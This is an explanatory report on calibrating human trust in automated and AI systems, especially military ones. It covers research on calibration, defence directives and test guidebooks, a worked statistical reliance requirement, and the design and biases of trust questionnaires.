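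- With purpose alone, she knows that the army bought the vehicle to carry supplies in all weathers, which tells her what somebody hoped it would do.

Lee and See cite research on trust between people which suggests that trust based on one reason is fragile and trust based on several is more stable. Stable trust can still be misplaced, since an operator's reasons for trusting a machine may all be outdated. The greater benefit of having several reasons is probably that she can check them against each other. If she knows that a vehicle steers by camera, but it gets through fog ten times in a row, she should ask whether someone has changed the sensor.

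### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Trust is calibrated when its level matches what the machine can do. *The more you know* (Kraus, 2019) traces this idea to Muir (1987) and describes an exact match between trust and capability, with neither misuse nor disuse. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds the machine's capability and "distrust" for trust that falls short of it.

Suppose the ground vehicle that does worse in fog faces fog on half of its days. To put trust on the same scale as capability, suppose operators express their trust as the chance that a route is passable. This is a simplification, because a stated chance is closer to a belief than to an attitude. A steady operator gives every route the same chance. An optimistic operator adjusts for the weather but always rates the vehicle five percentage points too high.

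| | Clear days | Fog | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passable routes | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Steady operator's trust | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Optimistic operator's trust | 95% | 65% | 80% |

The steady operator's trust in the vehicle is exactly right on average, but every day it is off by 15 points, too low in clear weather and too high in fog. A researcher who compared only the averages would call her perfectly calibrated and the optimistic operator slightly overtrusting.

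The steady operator's trust lacks resolution, which is how closely changes in trust follow changes in capability. Her trust stays the same when the vehicle's capability varies by 30 points, while the optimistic operator's trust varies by the full 30.

This affects when each operator uses the vehicle. Suppose they can instead plan a route by hand, which works 80 per cent of the time in any weather. The steady operator thinks the vehicle is less reliable than that, so she always plans by hand and succeeds 80 per cent of the time. The optimistic operator uses the vehicle on clear days and plans by hand in fog, so she succeeds 85 per cent of the time. The steady operator's unvarying trust has led to disuse of the vehicle on clear days. If planning by hand works only 70 per cent of the time, the same trust leads her to misuse the vehicle by relying on it in fog as well, and she succeeds 75 per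 cent of the time, against 80 per cent for her colleague.

Functional specificity is the degree to which a person's trust distinguishes between a machine's functions and modes. Suppose the ground vehicle steers by camera but stops for obstacles by radar, which works as well in fog as in clear air. An operator who sees it leave the road in fog might switch everything off, including the radar stop. If her trust were more specific, she would take over the steering and leave the stopping to the vehicle. The Army told its crews to trust "the Patriot system", although Patriot was much better at hitting ballistic missiles than at recognising friendly aircraft.

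Temporal specificity means that trust follows capability from moment to moment. Fog, for example, can make a vehicle less capable within minutes. An operator whose trust has little temporal specificity may gradually lose confidence over a foggy month, as failures add up, but still accept a route from the vehicle minutes after fog comes down. Lee and See include adjustments to changes in context as well as to failures, so an operator can lower her trust when she sees the fog, before anything goes wrong.

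### What influences trust

*A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined the experimental evidence available at the time. It used 164 pairwise effect sizes from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. In the table, *g* is the difference in trust between two groups or conditions, measured in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation with trust.

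| Factors | *g* | *r* |
|---|---|---|
| All factors | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| The person | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| The automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| The environment | Too few effects | Too few effects |

The automation's characteristics mattered more than the person's on both measures, but only slightly more in the pairwise comparisons. A correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 17 per cent of the variation in trust, and one of 0.16 to less than 3 per cent.

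Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine, though they say this needs more investigation. They describe a 1993 experiment in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53 per cent of its failures, while low scorers caught 19 per cent.

Later meta-analyses added evidence on the role of the environment. *Evolving Trust in Robots* (Hancock and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that the person, the robot and the context all matter for trust. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) lists the correlations of these factors with trust as 0.60 for the robot's performance, 0.45 for its other attributes, 0.22 to 0.27 for the person, and 0.17 to 0.27 for the team and the task.

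Researchers have also extended the study of trust from automation and robots to AI in general. Kaplan, Kessler and Brill, in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, found that reliability predicts trust, but so do some factors with no bearing on the AI's performance, such as human-like qualities, which raise trust. They present these findings as useful to designers who want to raise or lower trust. But if a friendly voice raises trust without improving the agent, people whose trust was calibrated will now trust the agent too much.

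Yu (2025), in *Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context*, pooled 592 effects from 120 studies. Trust correlated at 0.32 with human-like qualities, 0.26 with transparency and 0.24 with performance. The correlation with performance is far below the 0.60 that another meta-analysis found for robots, perhaps because people can see a robot drop something but may never learn whether a hiring algorithm was right. The two meta-analyses also define performance differently. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, likewise found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust across 90 studies.

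These figures show what is associated with higher trust, not what makes trust more accurate. Yu found that people who trusted AI more performed worse, with a correlation of −0.38. This result may not hold up because few studies measured the consequences of trust, but it would be expected if many participants trusted untrustworthy AI.

### Whether trust is the right target

Calibrating trust matters because trust influences what operators do. Muir and Moray found a high positive correlation between operators' trust in automation and their use of it, and operators who trusted it more monitored it less. Lee and See claim more cautiously that trust guides reliance but does not completely determine it, since an operator may trust a machine but have no time to engage it. They still consider trust important because procedures cannot cover every situation, and operators need something else to guide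 them when no procedure applies.

The evidence on the other side comes largely from *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), which collected published correlations between people's self-reported trust and their dependence on automation. The average was 0.15, which means that trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in dependence. Individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71. Muir and Moray's study contributed the highest, but also one of −0.16, each from only six participants. Trust was a somewhat better predictor of how often people looked at the automation, with an average correlation of −0.31.

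Patton concludes that researchers should not treat trust and dependence as interchangeable, and the figures support that well. They are weaker evidence that trust has no effect on what operators do, because they compare different people. Suppose two operators both accept the vehicle's routes on clear days and reject them in fog. One rates her trust at 6 out of 7 on clear days and 4 in fog, while the other gives lower ratings overall, 4 and 2. The difference in trust between the two women does not predict any difference in reliance, but each relies on the vehicle exactly when her own trust is high. Calibration depends on whether an operator's reliance changes when her own trust does. In studies that varied the automation's reliability, Patton found that trust and dependence generally rose and fell together, although Patton and Wickens (2024) report in *The relationship of trust and dependence*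 that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised dependence.

Patton's experiments suggest one reason for the gap. In a warehouse task and a hostile-ship detection task, participants used automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their confidence in themselves. The operators choosing between the vehicle's route and one planned by hand face the same comparison. An operator who overrates her own map reading may reject good routes even if she judges the vehicle accurately, and more information about the vehicle will not correct her view of her own skill.

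In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, written at the Institute for Defense Analyses, Tate (2021) proposes that operators should rely on a system appropriately, while the authorities who permit its use need justified confidence that it is trustworthy. Tate defines a trustworthy system as one that does what it should, does nothing undesirable, and will dependably be used correctly by its intended users. This definition is sensible for a buyer, but it makes calibration circular, because operators cannot decide how far to rely on a system by asking how trustworthy it is if its trustworthiness depends on their relying on it correctly. For calibration, operators should instead match their trust to what the system can do in the conditions at hand.

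Reliance also has a drawback as a target, because it does not show how operators would act in conditions they have not yet faced. Two operators may both correctly accept every route the vehicle proposes during a clear week, even though only one of them would reject its routes in fog. Their behaviour would not reveal this difference until fog arrived. Asking about their trust in fog might reveal it earlier, provided that their answers predict what they would do.

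### Enough trust for the mission

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for trust that is "good enough" for the task, which they call trust satisficing. They consider dangerous work such as search and rescue, where people may have to work with robots they have never used. The trust such a team needs changes during a mission, even if nobody makes a mistake. A rover may need little trust to map an empty building on its own, whereas a drone flying near civilians needs much more.

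When people's trust does not match the trust a task requires, Webb and Hunt see three remedies. The team can build trust, for example by explaining the robot's behavior or letting people watch it succeed. It can reduce trust by warning people that a task may be beyond the robot. Or it can lower the trust the task requires by giving a person more control. In the fog, the operator could steer the vehicle herself and would then need to trust only its radar stop.

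Lowering the trust a mission requires is the most useful of these ideas, because it works even when nobody can improve the machine or the operator's opinion of it. Raising trust to meet the requirement is riskier. If a mission needs the operator to accept routes in fog, and those routes fail four times in ten, raising her trust until she accepts them causes misuse. Webb and Hunt allow for overtrust, but deciding whether to build or dampen trust still requires calibration, the comparison of trust with capability.

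Many decisions do not need exact calibration, however. When a route planned by hand works 80 per cent of the time, the optimistic operator still decides correctly with trust that is five points too high, because her estimates fall on the right side of 80 per cent in both kinds of weather. If tiredness cut her own success rate to 62 per cent, the same error would lead her to accept the vehicle's routes in fog, because she would believe they work 65 per cent of the time when they really work 60 per cent of the time. "Good enough" trust is therefore easiest to define when the alternatives are fixed, but Webb and Hunt expect them to keep changing.

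### Whether one can trust a machine at all

Trust between people depends heavily on motives, which Lee and See acknowledge automation lacks. A person may also behave well to keep someone's trust, but an ordinary machine does not know or care whether its operator trusts it. On this view, "trust" in a vehicle is just an expectation that it will work. Yu's results partly support this view, since trust in AI correlated at 0.70 with its perceived ability but only at 0.27 with perceived benevolence and 0.20 with perceived integrity.

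People treat machines and people differently when they delegate. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some could hand it to an automatic controller, and others to what they thought was another operator but was really the same controller. Trust was more closely related to delegation when participants believed they were dealing with a machine. One explanation is that they felt solely responsible for what the machine did, but felt that they shared responsibility with a human partner.

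Still, operators sometimes talk as if they had more than expectations of a robot. Webb and Hunt's team had 22 participants each work with two robots in a simulated search, and deliberately interrupted communications. One participant complained that the robot had not come to help, and added, "Once you've broken the trust, there is no trust." An operator who feels let down may stop using a robot whose only fault was a lost radio link. Researchers who want to predict reliance therefore have reason to study this attitude, even if it involves a mistake about what robots are.

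Lee and See answer that a machine carries the intentions of the people who designed it. This makes the most sense for trust based on purpose. A crew that trusts a missile system because the army says it is fit for the job is trusting the army and the manufacturer. Both have motives, and a commander can ask both for evidence.

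## How armed forces turn trust into a design and test requirement

A commander can ask a manufacturer for evidence about an agent, but that evidence exists only if someone ran the right test. In a defence programme, testers mostly check what the requirements specify. A requirement states what a system must do, precisely enough for a contractor to build to it and a tester to check it. "Operators shall trust the system" is too vague to be a requirement, because a contractor cannot work out from it what to build and a tester cannot recognise a failure.

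American guidance mostly turns trust into requirements for what the machine must display and what its operator must be able to make it do. Measuring whether operators then rely on the machine correctly has proved harder.

### Barriers to trust and the weapons directive

In the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), the panel named six barriers to trust between people and autonomous machines:

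- The machine senses and reasons differently from a person, so it may be acting on different assumptions about its surroundings.
- It may not detect that it has left the conditions its designers assumed, or that an enemy is feeding it false GPS signals.
- People may find its behaviour hard to observe, predict, direct or audit.
- People and machine may have different goals. The board mentions airline accidents of the 1990s in which the crew wanted to stay on the approach path while the flight computer was executing a go-around.
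- The interface may be too slow for urgent situations.
- The machine may learn, and so outgrow the tests it has passed.

Later guidance uses much of this vocabulary. A machine is observable if its teammates can see the relevant information about its state, and predictable if it also gives them enough advance signs of what it will do. It is directable if they can correct or stop it in time. It is auditable if it keeps an unalterable record of its reasoning that people can understand.

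The board wanted designers to establish a system's trustworthiness before it enters service and to build in indicators of how that trustworthiness changes with circumstances. It also suggested giving operators a machine's training history, similar to a soldier's service record. But it is less clear what anyone could infer from a list of a neural network's training runs than from a soldier's two years in the desert.

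The board also wanted the Pentagon to adopt autonomy faster, and it proposed demonstrations that would show military value "while also building warfighter trust". A demonstration can raise trust, but sailors who watch an uncrewed submarine find mines on a day its sponsors chose learn little about when it will miss them.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version 2023). The operator's interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by showing which actions they must perform and which the system will perform. It must also give "transparent feedback on system status" and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These features would all have helped the tactical director in the F/A-18 shootdown. The directive's provisions on the interface do not mention trust.

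The earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), required "traceable" rather than "transparent" feedback. A log read a week later can make feedback traceable, whereas "transparent" suggests that the operator understands the feedback at the time. The provision includes no test for either word. The 2023 text also requires technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can see into, audit and explain. Scharre (2023), who annotated the directive for the Center for a New American Security, connects this addition to the rise of deep learning after 2012.

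The directive leaves the details to the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, who must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for the parts of a weapon that do not use AI and work with the chief AI officer on testable versions of the department's ethical principles for AI. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. Supervised systems that defend an installation against very fast or very numerous attacks are exempt. The exemption seems to cover Patriot when it defends a base against ballistic missiles, although the interface provisions would still apply.

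AI in these weapons must also follow the department's 2022 Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway. One of the pathway's tenets is "warfighter trust", which the department intends to secure through training, testing, monitoring and user feedback. The pathway's desired end state is trust among warfighters, leaders and the American public. An operator has to decide whether to accept a particular recommendation, but the public never does, so public trust can only mean confidence in the institution.

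GlobalSpec, a catalogue of standards, lists no version of the directive after January 2023. In a January 2026 monograph, the US Army War College Press (2026) urged the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to change the policy's emphasis when updating it. The updated policy would define appropriate human judgment throughout an engagement, instead of fixating on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. That would put more weight on the commander's decision whether to launch. The commander would need to know beforehand where the weapon works and where it does not, because even a good display during the mission would come too late to inform that decision.

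### Getting requirements from operators

An "understandable" interface means something different to a truck driver than to a satellite controller, so each programme has to work out what its own operators must understand. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) offers a method. The team, mostly at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, collected general requirements from the research literature and sorted them into ten themes, including observability, predictability, directability and calibrated trust. A programme then adapts the general requirements in three steps.

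The first step is to interview at least three to five people who currently do each job. Each interview takes about 90 minutes. For the first half hour, the interviewer describes the planned system and asks about the person's work and the automation they already use. The remaining questions are meant to draw out specific incidents. For example, the interviewer asks when the person was last confused about what a system was doing, in what conditions it gives unreliable information (as when communications fail in a canyon), and which part of the job would worry them most if an inexperienced colleague took over.

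Next, analysts tag each statement in the notes with no more than two or three themes. They keep enough context for the statement to make sense by itself. For example, "Yes, it takes into account the terrain" is useless a month later unless the note also records that the question was about how the software calculates movement times.

Finally, the analysts write the requirements. They can do this by making a general requirement specific. For an autonomous telescope, the general requirement that operators can redirect the automation's tasks becomes two specific ones: the operator can change the scan pattern, and can intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome. The analysts can also start from what someone said. In interviews about an Army planning tool, someone asked for some indication of confidence in its recommendations. The team turned this into a "user story", a short statement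 of who wants what, in which a planner asks for confidence levels along with the data and the calculation behind them.

The table applies the method to the supply vehicle that steers by camera and uses radar to stop for obstacles. The middle column paraphrases general requirements from the guide, and the right-hand column is an illustration.

| Theme | General requirement | Version for the supply vehicle |
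|---|---|---|
| Observability | Give accurate, continuing feedback on reliability and what affects it | The display shall show what share of recent routes proved passable in weather like today's |
| Predictability | Communicate goals, abilities and limits so that people can predict its actions | Before departure, the display shall list the conditions in which the vehicle will stop and wait |
| Directability | Let the operator override the automation and take partial or full control | The operator shall be able to take over the steering within two seconds and leave the radar stop on |
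| Calibrated trust | Convey where people can rely on the system, where they must watch it more closely and where its performance is unacceptable | The display shall mark each stretch of a route as suitable, doubtful or unsuitable for the camera |

An engineer can check every entry in the right-hand column without asking whether anyone trusts the vehicle, which makes the method practical but limits what it can guarantee. Each of the guide's eleven general requirements under calibrated trust describes something the machine must do or show, but none sets a measure of whether operators' trust matches the machine's capability. A vehicle could meet all eleven while its operators kept accepting bad routes in fog.

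The interviews are also limited because the experts know the current system but have to imagine how the planned one will fail. With three people per role, which McDermott and colleagues call a bare minimum, the interviews may miss rare failures.

Programmes can partly make up for this by going back to operators once there is a prototype. In July 2017 the MITRE team tested a set of evaluation questions on Advanced IMPACT, an experimental control station from which an operator directs several uncrewed vehicles by calling "plays". A progress bar showed what the agent was working on, such as retrieving routes. But when the agent started a play itself, the play appeared in a list and the operator had to investigate why the agent had started it. The team gave the questions as a written questionnaire, but answers got shorter and less useful towards the end, so the guide now recommends asking them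 aloud.

### What the Pentagon tells its testers

The Department of Defense's September 2025 test guidebook treats trustworthiness as easier to measure objectively than trust, and lists what makes a system trustworthy. The system must first of all perform effectively. It must also be safe, secure, reliable, available and maintainable, requirements that would apply to conventional vehicles too. The remaining requirements are more specific to autonomous systems: people must be able to understand the system, it must report problems it cannot handle, and people must be able to control it when its other properties fail.

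Testers are supposed to identify the conditions in which a system works, those in which it does not, and those in which its performance is unknown. For the supply vehicle, a report might give separate success rates for clear days and fog, and state that nobody has tested it in snow.

The guidebook leaves differences in people's experience, education and personality to military leaders, who can address them in training. Some of its methods measure personal trust, but none is meant to improve it. This division of work is reasonable, since test teams can't retrain personnel. However, if trustworthiness includes being understandable, testers have to find out who understands the system. A veteran and a recruit may give different results, so trustworthiness, which is supposed to be objective, would depend partly on the operator.

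The guidebook describes the models and measures for human-autonomy teaming as "not yet comprehensive or mature". Nine years earlier, the Defense Science Board had listed "trust calibration under defined conditions" among the capabilities likely to be available in the near term.

The guidebook gives several reasons for the difficulty. Evaluating a team takes more than questionnaires about what users thought of the system. Existing assessments rely on single-use test cases that do not treat the person and the machine as partners. An agent may behave differently from one scenario to the next, which changes how the operator behaves. Test instruments often do not show what the agent was prioritising at a given moment. There is no history of battles fought with autonomous systems from which to predict how units will use them. Programmes often have little money for measuring human performance. The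 guidebook warns that if testers neglect these problems, operators' expectations may diverge from what the system can do.

The recommended methods cover three areas: whether everyone knows who controls what, whether people and agents perceive and anticipate the situation correctly, and whether they share information in time. What testers should concentrate on depends on the human's role:

- If a person must approve each action, testers check whether the interface lets her make an informed decision about the system's recommendation.
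- If she supervises and can step in, they check whether the system detects anomalies and alerts her, and whether she responds effectively.
- If nobody supervises, they check whether the system stays within its commander's intent.

They also have to test the switches between these arrangements, including the case where the system expects someone to intervene and nobody does. The guidebook advises them to account for stress, workload and fatigue. It suggests measures such as accuracy, response time and how well the team met the commander's intent, but sets no pass marks for them. It also acknowledges that the methods assume people respond in predictable ways that carry over to other settings, an assumption that may not hold under stress.

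Testers can find some teaming problems without measuring trust. The guidebook describes a team's hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft that was controlled by a neural network and had already gone through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes. The team mapped who or what controlled each function and asked what would happen if a command came too late, lasted too long or never came. They found 50 more safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the flight-test procedures. Some handovers between person and machine were ambiguous, and the manoeuvre for returning control to a person might have been unsafe. A trust survey could easily have missed these problems, because a pilot may be confident in a handover that does not work.

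### A centre for measuring calibrated trust

In 2023 the Pentagon set up the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE) to work on the missing measures. CaTE is a joint effort of the Pentagon's research and engineering office and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Although the centre is named for trust measurement, DefenseScoop's *Pentagon to launch pilot focused on ‘calibrated trust’ in AI* describes its purpose as helping the military assess the trustworthiness of AI systems.

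Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* reports that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust. The centre is to develop both methods that supply evidence about systems and measures of how well people's trust is calibrated. It plans to do this partly through experiments that mix live and simulated equipment with a person in the loop. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Short, Cady and colleagues, reports that an Army laboratory has collected trust data from more than 80 soldiers as part of the work.

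CaTE's guidebook came out on 11 April 2025. In it, Andrew Mellinger, Tyler Brooks, Christopher Fairfax and Daniel Justice address lethal autonomous weapons that contain machine-learning models, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a set of research notes. The guidebook recommends ways to develop and test such weapons that consider both the system's trustworthiness and the operator's trust. It treats calibrated trust as a process in which people's interactions with a machine move towards an ideal, where they trust it as much as its strengths and weaknesses warrant.

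Defining calibration as a process makes sense for training, because operators do adjust with experience. It is less suited to testing, because a tester needs to know whether the operators are already calibrated at the time of the test. The Pentagon's own test guidebook, published five months later, described the measures as immature.

### A requirement with numbers in it

Suppose an army wants to replace the requirement "Operators shall trust the system" with one it can test for the supply vehicle's route planner. It could write, "In a test of 200 recommended routes, of which 40 are wrong, operators shall reject at least 80 per cent of the wrong ones." To pass, operators must reject at least 32 of the wrong routes.

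Under this wording, an operator who rejects every route gets a perfect score, so the army also requires operators to accept at least 90 per cent of the 160 good routes, or 144. Operators who just meet both conditions make 176 right decisions out of 200, or 88 per cent, compared with 80 per cent for those who accept every route.

Now suppose the operators reject exactly 32 of the 40 wrong routes. The observed rate is 80 per cent, but another 40 routes might have given a different figure. If the true rate is *p* and the decisions are independent, the observed proportion has a standard error of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40). A 95 per cent interval contains every value of *p* for which the observed 0.8 is within 1.96 standard errors:

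|0.8 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/40).

Solving this gives a range of about 0.65 to 0.90, so the team the army bought may miss anywhere from one bad route in ten to more than one in three.

The pass mark is unreliable in both directions. Operators whose true rate is only 70 per cent would pass, by rejecting 32 or more, about 11 per cent of the time. Operators who just meet the standard, with a true rate of exactly 80 per cent, would fail 41 per cent of the time.

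A stricter pass mark screens out more weak teams but also fails more good ones. If the army demands 37 rejections out of 40, a team with a true rate of 80 per cent will pass only about 3 per cent of the time, so a pass is good evidence that the team's true rate is above 80 per cent. But a team that catches 90 per cent of bad routes will fail more than half the time. The only way to reduce both errors is to test more. Narrowing the interval to about five percentage points either side takes about 250 wrong routes, which means 1,250 recommendations if one in five is wrong.

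These calculations assume that the 40 decisions are independent, but they are not, because operators differ. Suppose ten operators each see 20 routes, four of them wrong. Eight operators catch all four and two catch none. The total is still 32 out of 40, but the sample is effectively ten people, eight of whom notice bad routes. The same calculation with 8 out of 10 gives an interval from 49 to 94 per cent. Real operators would rarely divide so neatly, so the right interval probably lies between this one and the narrower one based on 40 independent decisions.

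The army passed this group even though two of its members accept any route. It could require each operator to catch at least three of the four wrong routes, but four routes are too few to judge an individual. In a group of ten operators who each catch 80 per cent of wrong routes on average, there is an 86 per cent chance that at least one would fail.

### When trust becomes the target

Requiring trust in a contract gives the contractor a reason to produce it by the cheapest means, such as giving the system a confident tone of voice instead of a camera that works in fog. The Department of Defense raises the general problem in its test guidebook, advising policymakers against fixed metrics and citing Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

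For example, suppose the contractor tries two displays with the same route planner. One shows the route and its weak points, while the other presents every route confidently.

| | Plain display | Persuasive display |
|---|---|---|
| Average trust rating, out of 7 | 4.8 | 6.1 |
| Good routes accepted, out of 160 | 144 | 158 |
| Bad routes rejected, out of 40 | 32 | 10 |
| Right decisions, out of 200 | 176 | 168 |

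Operators trust the persuasive display more and accept more good routes with it, but they also send 30 convoys down bad routes instead of 8. A contract that rewarded the trust rating would therefore pay for a display that leads operators to send 22 more convoys down bad routes.

Official and academic writing on defence does not always distinguish between increasing trust and calibrating it. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021) describes the armed forces' trust in such systems as "currently underdeveloped" and proposes closing "trust gaps". This wording suggests that more trust would be better, as does the 2022 pathway, which makes trust the desired end state. By contrast, Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI when CaTE began, told Carnegie Mellon University that "the human has to understand the capabilities and limitations" of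 a system to use it responsibly. The 2025 test guidebook likewise aims for "appropriately calibrated trust". The people who have to run tests generally ask for calibration, while calls for more trust tend to come from documents about adoption.

One reply to the objection is to make deserved reliance the target, and reward a contractor when operators accept good advice and reject bad advice. Tate's paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) applies a similar standard to transparency. It treats explanations as useful when they "improve appropriate reliance by humans" or increase stakeholders' confidence in the claims made for a system. A smooth explanation could meet the second criterion just by being persuasive, but Tate rules this out by requiring elsewhere in the paper that confidence be justified.

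A reliance test catches the persuasive display, which fails the 80 per cent requirement by a wide margin. But a contractor can game this test too, by choosing wrong routes that are easy to spot, such as ones that run into a lake, by training the test operators on the errors they will see, or by picking unusually sceptical operators. An army can prevent most of this by having independent testers draw the wrong routes from the planner's past failures, keep them secret, and use soldiers from the units that will get the vehicle. It also has to repeat the test when the software changes.

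The frequency of errors is harder to deal with. When one route in five is wrong, operators soon learn to look for mistakes. If the finished planner gets one route in a thousand wrong, soldiers in the field may go months without seeing a bad one, and test-range scores will probably overstate how well they catch errors. Testers could reproduce the real rate, but they would need 40,000 routes to collect 40 errors.

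## Measuring trust with questionnaires

A trust questionnaire takes a few minutes, whereas testing how operators rely on an agent that rarely errs can take thousands of recommendations. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI measure it with questionnaires. There is little agreement on which questionnaire to use. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025) cites a review that found 30 different scales, and many researchers write their own questions.

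### How researchers build a trust scale

A scale is a set of statements, called items, that people rate. Researchers combine the ratings into a score. Ideally, they start by defining trust, then write more items than they need and have a sample of people answer them. A single item would be quicker, but the answer would depend heavily on how each person interpreted it. Averaging the ratings of several items cancels some of that noise.

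The next step is to check which answers are correlated. Suppose people who call a vehicle dependable also tend to call it reliable, but are no more likely than others to say they know how it steers. The items then seem to reflect two opinions. Researchers use factor analysis to look for such groups. It explains the correlations among many items with a few unobserved quantities, called factors. Each item has a loading on each factor, which measures how strongly the two are related. In an exploratory analysis, researchers use the data to choose the number of factors. In a confirmatory analysis, they propose a structure in advance and test how well it fits the data.

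A scale also has to be reliable, meaning consistent. The usual measure is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r*, its standardised form is

α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

Twelve items that correlate at only 0.3 on average have a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, which most researchers would accept. Adding items raises alpha, and so does asking the same thing twice in different words.

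A trust scale is valid if it measures trust and not something else. To test this, researchers check whether scores fall when the machine performs worse, whether they correlate with related attitudes, and whether they predict how people behave. The last check matters most to an army and is the hardest to run.

The table compares three scales that defence researchers use.

| | Jian scale | Trust Perception Scale-HRI | TOAST |
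|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 12 | 40, with a shorter version | 9 |
| Answers | 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely) | 0 to 100 per cent of the time | 1 to 7 |
| Sample items, paraphrased | The system deceives; I am wary of it; I can depend on it | How often will the robot malfunction, follow directions, tell the truth? | I know its limits; it performs consistently; it rarely surprises me |
| Factors | One proposed, two found later | No factor analysis | Understanding and performance |
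| People in the original studies | 157 students | Participants in six experiments | Military-affiliated and civilian samples |
| Score | Reverse the five distrust items, then add or average | Reverse the negative items, then average | Average all items, or each factor separately |

### The Jian scale

Earlier questionnaires reflected their designers' theories of trust. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wanted to start instead from how people understand the word. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and distrust and sorted a list of related words. Another 120 students rated how closely each of 96 words was related to trust or distrust, and the team kept 30. Then 30 more students, ten of them thinking specifically about machines, rated the similarity of all 435 pairs of those words.

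A cluster analysis, which groups words that people consider similar, produced 12 clusters for trust in machines, and the team wrote one statement for each. The words "cruel" and "harm" led to a statement that the system's action will have a harmful outcome. A cluster that included honesty, reliability, friendship and love led to the statement "The system is reliable".

The scale is therefore based on students' judgments about words, not their ratings of a machine they had used. Jian and colleagues called it a "proposed" scale and suggested validating it by degrading an automated system and checking that ratings and use both fell. The journal version appeared in 2000. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires at George Mason University, found no definition of trust in it and no test of reliability or validity. At least 100 reports nevertheless used the scale unaltered,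 according to *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019).

Later evidence is more favourable. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports a study in which 540 people read descriptions of AI applications, such as a self-driving car, that performed well or badly, or treated users fairly or unfairly. The better versions scored at least 1.5 standard deviations higher on the Jian scale. Together with a few other variables, the scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variation in people's intention to use the applications. But the study did not measure behaviour, and people who have just reported trusting a car will probably also say they would follow its recommendations.

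### Whether distrust is a separate dimension

Jian and colleagues concluded that trust and distrust are opposites because the 96 words' average ratings for trust and for distrust correlated at −0.95 when students were thinking about machines. This shows that words associated with trust are not associated with distrust, but it does not show that an operator who trusts a vehicle more will distrust it less.

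When people rate actual or described machines, the items divide into two groups, trust and distrust. Scharowski and colleagues had 1,485 people watch interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. A single factor fitted their answers poorly, while separate factors for trust and distrust fitted acceptably. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024) found the same two factors in 503 questionnaires from six US Army experiments (*Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*).

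The Army data also show why alpha alone cannot establish that the items measure a single factor. After reverse-scoring, the distrust items correlate with one another at 0.64 on average, and the trust items at 0.76, but the correlation between the two groups averages only 0.41. The formula above still gives an alpha of 0.94 for all twelve items. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* reports the same alpha and takes it as a sign that the items measure a similar thing, but the figure is compatible with two factors.

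A single score can also make operators with different needs look alike. A newcomer who knows nothing about the supply vehicle might rate every trust item 2 and every distrust item 2. A veteran who has seen it do well on clear days and badly in fog might rate the trust items 4 and the distrust items 5. Their combined scores are almost the same, at 3.7 and 3.6, but the newcomer needs experience with the vehicle and the veteran needs to know when fog is coming.

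The two factors may still be an artefact of the questionnaire. The distrust items are all negative and all come first. If some people answer negative statements differently, or read the first few more carefully, a factor analysis will find two groups of items even if there is only one attitude. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that it cannot rule out an effect of the reversed items. Researchers could test this by adding negative versions of the trust items, such as "I cannot depend on the system", and mixing up the order. If these grouped with the distrust items, wording would be the more likely explanation.

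Wright and colleagues recommend reporting separate scores for trust and distrust, which takes no extra effort, but their own example supports this only modestly. In an experiment with 20 participants, the combined score was significantly lower when people had to supply an agent's missing reasons than when the agent supplied them. When the researchers scored trust and distrust separately, the fall in trust was only marginally significant and the rise in distrust was not significant.

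### Why scores lean upwards

Gutzwiller and colleagues tested the Jian scale for bias and found its scores skewed towards positive ratings. The wording and order of the items may explain this. The scale opens with five distrust items, including statements that the system is deceptive or underhanded, which few people would say about a route planner. If an operator rates all five distrust items 1 and every trust item 4, the midpoint, her average after the distrust items are reverse-scored is 5.25 out of 7. That looks like fairly high trust, although she feels neutral about the machine. Having just denied that it is deceptive or harmful, she may also feel that she ought to rate it higher on the trust items that follow.

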